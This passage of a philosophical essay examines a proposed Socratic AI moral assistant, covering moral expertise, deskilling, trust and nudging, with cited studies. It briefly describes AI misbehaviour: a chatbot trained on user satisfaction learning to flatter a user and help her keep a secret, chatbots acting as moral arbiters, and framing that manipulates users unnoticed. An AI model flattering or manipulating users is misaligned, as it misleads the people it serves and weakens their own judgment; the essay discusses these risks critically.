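A flattering SocrAI would immediately accept Ana's distinction between the garage and herself, then help her keep the secret. Lara's trust in the program's learning looks optimistic here, because user satisfaction is easier to measure than better argument, and a company would be tempted to train the program on satisfaction. Lara imagined the program discovering the tactic of leaving vague words uncorrected and following the user's argument, but at first this would look just like flattery.

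Ordinary chatbots can also go to the opposite extreme. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes a group of them in which the AI acted as a moral arbiter on spending, dating and careers. It told people what they "should" and "must" do instead of directing them back to their own values. The users kept asking whether they were doing the right thing, and often accepted the verdict with "you're right". A Socratic program would have to resist both the model's habits and many users' wishes.

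### Does a questioner need moral expertise?

Richter argues more generally that the people designing artificial moral experts haven't worked out what moral competence is, and so could neither build it nor recognise it. If a program follows rules, someone must decide beforehand which principle wins when two conflict. If it learns from examples, it reinforces the behaviour in them, whether or not that behaviour is justified. People work out such questions by exchanging reasons and objections. For instance, cutting expensive treatment for the elderly may look sensible to a utilitarian until someone objects that it fails to treat people equally. For Richter, moral competence includes thinking of such objections and drawing analogies, as Geoff must when he wonders how much a talking shellfish resembles a mussel.

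Much of Richter's argument supports Lara. SocrAI is meant to ask for reasons and raise objections, and Richter allows that language models might be able to join in such exchanges. He worries most about systems that affirm what users already prefer. He calls the reflective nudges that Lara and Rodríguez-López proposed a viable way around that problem, if experiments show that they work. Still, he concludes that artificial experts as people now build them cannot improve us morally.

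Richter contrasts his caution with the work of Blanca Rodríguez-López and Jon Rueda, both co-authors of Lara's, whom he credits with defending the possibility of moral expertise and its use in machines. Their paper appeared in 2023, so it is not a reply to him. Richter doesn't deny that moral expertise exists, but he follows the philosopher Alison Hills in distinguishing knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why, and he ties expertise to understanding. The distinction matters more for SocrAI than for an adviser. A machine that always gave the right verdict would be a useful adviser even if it couldn't explain itself, but it couldn't question Ana, because that requires following her reasons.

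### A questioner that knows its user

Socrates often knew the people he questioned, whereas SocrAI would have only Ana's answers, some sensor readings and its databases to work from. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini and colleagues propose iSAGE, a language model trained on the user's own messages, reflections and past choices. It would describe the values that this record suggests, give its level of confidence and the reasons for it, and point out where the user's conduct departs from her ideals. In their example, a woman named Alex says that family comes first, but her calendar shows longer and longer gaps between visits.

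Their proposal is purely theoretical, as they acknowledge, but a record like that would give a questioner good material. It might show that Ana was furious last year when a supplier hid a mistake from her firm. The danger is that the program treats the record as the standard. If Ana has covered for friends all her life, iSAGE could report that she puts loyalty first and would probably keep quiet. By Lara's 2021 standard of autonomy, loyalty would count as her own value only if she still endorsed it on reflection. Her past conduct is therefore a reason to question her, but it doesn't settle how she should answer.

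Giubilini and colleagues also suspect that the Socratic assistant's emphasis on logical rigour favours cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are beliefs that can be true or false, and leaves too little room for emotion. This charge is awkward for Lara and Deckers because they made emotion essential to moral judgment in the Geoff case, where Geoff stops because he is touched and any argument comes later. Lara wrote in 2021 that autonomous moral decisions always involve feeling as well as thought, yet he told designers to confine SocrAI to intellectual abilities.

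So the objection applies more to the design than to the theory behind it, and the design could change. SocrAI could ask Ana whether she would be ashamed if the client found out, and what she thinks of that feeling. It could ask this without taking a side, since she may decide that the shame is misplaced. These questions would also make SocrAI more like Socrates. In Plato's *Symposium*, Alcibiades says that Socrates is the only man who has ever made him feel ashamed.

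## Would using the assistant weaken moral skill and independence?

Alcibiades goes on to say that the shame never lasted. Whenever he left Socrates, he gave in again to his wish to please the crowd. Lara's assistant would have the same weakness if it improved Ana's judgment only while she was talking to it. It could even do harm if she came to depend on those conversations and judged worse without them than she had before she started using it.

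The philosopher Shannon Vallor called this sort of loss moral deskilling in a 2015 paper. She argues that people learn to judge well through repeated practice, so a technology that takes away the practice may eventually take away the ability. Landes and colleagues compare this loss to the way satellite navigation weakens people's ability to find their own way. A driver may not mind, since reading a map is only a means of getting somewhere and she may learn something more useful instead. But Landes and colleagues, following Vallor, think moral skill is valuable in itself, so getting better at cooking or driving couldn't make up for losing it.

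In 2019, Lara and Deckers used Vallor's argument against machines that make people's moral decisions for them. Their complaint that value-based advisers leave users passive is a milder version of the same argument. They didn't apply either version to their own assistant.

### Who learns to ask the questions?

Suppose Ana has talked to SocrAI for a year and has become good at answering its questions. She can define her terms and defend a distinction. But the program has found the facts, flagged when she used "loyalty" in two senses, kept a record of what she said about the garage and warned her when she was too tired to decide. When the client rings and asks whether the estimate is right, she has only a few seconds to put the questions to herself. She is like a chess player who has only ever solved puzzles. In a puzzle she knows there is a winning move to find, but in a real game she has to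 recognise for herself when to look for one.

Ana might still manage. Pupils of a good teacher often learn to anticipate the teacher's objections, and Ana has been hearing objections for a year. The program also leaves her one important task, which is to notice that she has a moral problem to bring to it.

Lara predicted in 2021 that users would eventually be able to decide critically and without help. Volkman and Gabriels quote a similar sentence of his with approval, as stating what moral enhancement should aim at. But Lara had no trial to support his prediction.

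The answer may depend on the function. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, distinguish training people before they face a moral question from helping them while they decide. SocrAI does both. Its warning that Ana is tired helps her while she is deciding, and she may need it again tomorrow. But O'Neill and colleagues point out that such warnings could have a lasting effect if she learned from them when she tends to decide badly and changed her habits. SocrAI's objections could also have a lasting effect if it asked Ana to guess the next one before making it, and made fewer as her guesses improved. A company that earned money from every conversation would have little reason to build this.

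Volkman and Gabriels add a worry about moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people excuse questionable conduct to themselves. Their example is a chief executive who avoids the moral side of a decision by talking only about economics. "The machine told me to" would be another excuse. They also point out that if people's judgment deteriorates, nobody will be able to correct the machine's mistakes, and that people will be more tempted to rely on it as it improves.

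They mainly criticize machines that give answers, and they think a variety of mentors would keep the risk small. That is plausible, since Ana can't obey both a Stoic and a Confucian when they disagree. SocrAI gives no orders, but Ana could still use its procedure as an excuse, as people already do with compliance checklists. She could tell the client afterwards that she had answered every question and that the program had found no contradiction.

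Jon Rueda, one of Lara's collaborators, had conceded much of this two months before Volkman and Gabriels' paper appeared. Rueda, then a doctoral student at Granada, and Rodríguez-López had just published an optimistic article on the Socratic assistant. In Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023), Rueda said that AI systems could manipulate people, and that users' moral abilities could suffer in the long term if they became dependent on these systems and started deferring to them on ethical decisions. He added that their article hadn't dealt with what would happen to the data from people's conversations.

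Rueda was inclined to be more protective of children, who are still developing their autonomy, although he noted that other technologies already shape their preferences. The danger for children is slightly different from deskilling, because those who grow up with the program might never learn to judge for themselves, whereas Ana could do so before she had it.

Ana's effort also affects whether she deserves credit for improving. Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, imagine two women who both lose their tempers, hold petty grudges, and cheat on their taxes and partners. Alison works on her character for years. Beth takes a pill that instantly gives her the character Alison ends up with. If an achievement is valuable because of the effort and ability behind it, Beth's improvement seems worth less than Alison's.

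Gordon and colleagues accept this conclusion for technologies that would produce the improvement on their own, but not for those that only help people work toward it. They think the objection doesn't apply to the Socratic assistant because nobody can improve by using it without thinking hard about its questions. They add that even an easy improvement can deserve praise if the person gives up something important for it, such as her own interests.

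This seems right about credit if the assistant works roughly as advertised. Gordon and colleagues call whether it does an open empirical question. But it doesn't answer Vallor's objection. A climber who follows a guide to the summit deserves credit for the effort, but she may still be unable to find the way alone.

### Answers and hints in experiments

Experiments in education give some idea of what people retain when they stop using AI. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* describes one in high-school mathematics. Pupils with unrestricted access to a tutor based on GPT-4 did better while practising but worse later without it. A version with guardrails meant to protect learning largely avoided this harm. *From automation to augmentation* describes a similar gap in writing, where students who used ChatGPT did better than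 their peers on a short task but showed no matching gain in knowledge.

These results count against machines that just hand out answers. They support SocrAI less strongly, because a tutor can avoid doing harm without building a skill. More encouragingly, *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* found that AI mentoring could help disadvantaged students manage their own learning when the AI was barred from supplying answers, focused on strategy and reflection, and followed rules for when to involve a human.

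Still, people can learn from answers too. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems with help from ChatGPT, help from human tutors or no help. Those given ChatGPT's worked solutions had learning gains of 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those without help. A worked solution, unlike a bare answer, shows the learner why the answer is right. The moral equivalent would be an adviser that explained its reasoning, and neither Lara nor Vallor gives a reason to think that nobody could learn from one.

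*Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* comes closer to Ana's situation, because its participants had to form an opinion and reach a decision. One chatbot ended its answers by hinting at something the user might want to ask about. People put more effort into gathering information and developing their opinions with this chatbot than with simpler ones, and they based their decisions on a wider range of perspectives. A chatbot that added information from one particular perspective didn't widen their view. But the study covered only what people did while they had the chatbot, so it couldn't show whether they would keep looking for other perspectives without it.

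Conversation alone may not be enough to make people reflect. *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?*, a paper on chatbots that recommend things, points out that users can answer every question from their strongest desires without asking whether they want to have those desires. It proposes a more inquisitive chatbot, which is close to what Lara wants.

However, chatbots that keep asking questions can be frustrating. In *Development and Implementation of an AI Tutor To Scaffold Problem-Solving*, chemistry students complained that the tutor kept questioning them when they were stuck. One who didn't know the answer said that it "just kept prompting me to think". A student on a course may have to put up with this, but Ana can ask an ordinary chatbot what to do, so SocrAI might lose the users who most need the practice.

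None of these studies tested moral skill, and the comparison with mathematics may make moral technology look better than it is. A pupil who can no longer solve equations gets wrong answers and a bad mark, but someone whose moral judgment has declined may never find out, because she would use the same judgment to assess herself.

Teng and colleagues' experiment did concern morality, and it suggests that conversations with chatbots can have lasting effects, but ratings of wrongness don't show whether people reason better or worse. To find that out, researchers could give people a Socratic assistant for several months, take it away, and ask them to reason about unfamiliar cases alone. The researchers would need to compare this group with people who had used an ordinary chatbot and people who had used none.

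### How much should people trust it?

Whether Ana keeps thinking for herself also depends on how she regards the program. In 2019 Lara and Deckers wanted users to trust it more than they would trust a human discussion partner. They suggested that it publish statistics on its past success, and concluded that if people developed their arguments with a machine more reliable than themselves, "resisting the force of reason will be much more difficult".

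That is meant as a recommendation, but it should worry anyone who cares about independence. When a machine that Ana considers more reliable than herself asks whether she is aware of a contradiction, she may give up one of her claims without ever offering her distinction between the garage's motive and her own. If the machine stops objecting, she may take that as approval of her conclusion. Lara and Deckers made nearly the same complaint about rival advisers.

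By 2021 Lara had given up on winning trust by matching the user's personality and moods. He still wanted people to trust SocrAI more than a human teacher, but now preferred to let users stop the conversation at any time and ask where information came from and what authority its source had. This is a clear improvement because users can check a source, while it is hard to know what a success rate would mean for a program that never tells anyone what is right.

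He accepted that an emotionally cold machine might put some people off, but expected them to get used to it, as people got used to the telephone. He thought it might even suit violent, irritable or shy people who find a human instructor difficult. His rule is harder to follow now that language models converse fluently, because a program that talks well will seem like a person to some users even if its designers leave out the face and fur.

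Landes and colleagues give the fullest account of the right attitude. They extend their distinction between deference and inspiration to machine design. An authority machine is designed for users to take its advice at face value, while an inspiration machine leaves them to make up their own minds. Landes and colleagues hold that design is never neutral between these attitudes, because the way a program presents its output affects how people treat it. Such neutrality is different from neutrality about moral values, since a program could favour no moral theory and still encourage obedience.

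They reject authority machines partly because they share Vallor's fear that people would lose practice. They also draw on Hills's distinction between knowing that an act is wrong and understanding why, since people need that understanding to judge new cases. Finally, they cite the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment. In her view, those who don't are free-riding on other people's thinking, and they won't notice when a priest or a philosopher leads everyone astray.

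Another advantage of inspiration is that its source doesn't need to know anything. Landes and colleagues imagine a biologist, Sonja, whose colleague always jokes that she has got her statistics wrong. One day the joke prompts her to rethink her draft, and she finds a real mistake. A language model could similarly prompt a moral insight without any moral understanding, which partly answers doubts about a machine's competence to question people. But Sonja usually laughs at the joke and forgets it, whereas she would have good reason to check if a colleague trained in statistics raised the same concern. So the assistant needs enough standing for people to take its questions seriously, but not so much that they obey it.

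Landes and colleagues favour the Socratic model partly because they think its conversational form lets it avoid the risk of becoming an authority. This overstates the benefit of conversation, since by their own account a question can imply a verdict, and the effect depends on how the user takes it. They are more convincing when they admit that an inspiration machine would be hard to establish because people expect assistants to make life easier.

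### Can it nudge people without manipulating them?

In their 2024 paper, Lara and Rodríguez-López ask whether SocrAI could use nudges without damaging the independence it is supposed to build. They distinguish three kinds. The first uses a mental shortcut to steer behaviour without any thought, as when a cafeteria puts fruit closest to people so that they pick it up. The second uses a shortcut to make people pay attention. The best-known example is the picture of a fly in a urinal, which catches men's eyes and makes them take more care. The third kind, informative nudges, gives people a reminder, a fact or a cooling-off period and leaves them to think, without relying on a shortcut.

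Critics often object that nudges threaten autonomy by preventing reflection. Lara and Rodríguez-López reply that someone who always takes the nearest food is equally autonomous whether the fruit is nearest by chance or because a nudger put it there. They take the charge of manipulation more seriously. A nudge is open to this charge if it serves criteria the person doesn't share, if she can't see what it is doing, or if she can't easily resist it. They require only that an attentive person could work out the nudge's purpose without much effort, even if she doesn't see it at once.

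Most of the nudges Lara and Rodríguez-López propose for SocrAI are visible and easy to resist. If Ana dismissed a piece of evidence, the program could stress how reliable the source was. A coloured traffic light could show whether she was in a fit state to decide. SocrAI could also remind her of an earlier statement that conflicts with what she has just said. This uses her wish to seem consistent, but she can easily tell what the reminder is for. Lara and Rodríguez-López don't mention the risk that, if she changed her mind for a good reason, this wish could push her back to her old view.

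Lara and Rodríguez-López reject one nudge that would have served their own purposes. People react differently to the same information depending on its wording, so SocrAI could phrase its questions to make users less sure of themselves. Socratic questioning is supposed to produce doubt, but users would notice this wording only after it had worked, if at all. Lara and Rodríguez-López compare it to road markings that make drivers feel they are going faster, so that they brake before they realise why. They add that it would spoil the conversation, because each answer shapes the next step in the argument, which might have gone another way if the user had seen the framing in time to object.

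This is a principled decision, but it deals only with intentional framing. SocrAI still has to choose how to word its questions, and "Will you hide the mistake?" and "Will you protect Tom?" describe the same act. The leanings it inherits from its language model will affect that choice, and Ana is unlikely to notice.

Lara and Rodríguez-López spend the least time on alien criteria. They hold that SocrAI's nudges pass this test because the assistant aims at neutrality. But an assistant can aim at neutrality without achieving it. If SocrAI favours equal consideration for everyone, its nudges will too, so they pass only if one already accepts that the assistant is neutral.

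Their discussion of virtual reality shows the difficulty. They reject scenes that would overwhelm users with compassion, because they are too hard to resist. They approve of the scenes Lara had proposed for training cognitive empathy, partly because those scenes would help users adopt an impartial point of view, which is one of the things in dispute for Ana.

They also want nudges to help people act on their conclusions. If Ana had decided to tell the client but kept putting it off, SocrAI could remind her of her decision. This is their best example, because the criterion is plainly her own. For users who lose confidence under constant questioning, they suggest regular progress reports and comparisons with other people. They admit that some users would find these nudges harder to resist than others would, so designers would need to study each user's psychology beforehand. That would mean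 collecting more of the personal data that worried Rueda.

The comparisons fit badly with the rest of the design. SocrAI would tell Ana when she reasons better than most users, but never when she reasons worse. She could guess that the program was trying to encourage her, but not what it had left out. Lara and Rodríguez-López want other nudges to reduce the influence of majority opinion on people's judgments, but the comparisons would teach Ana to measure her moral progress by her rank among other users.
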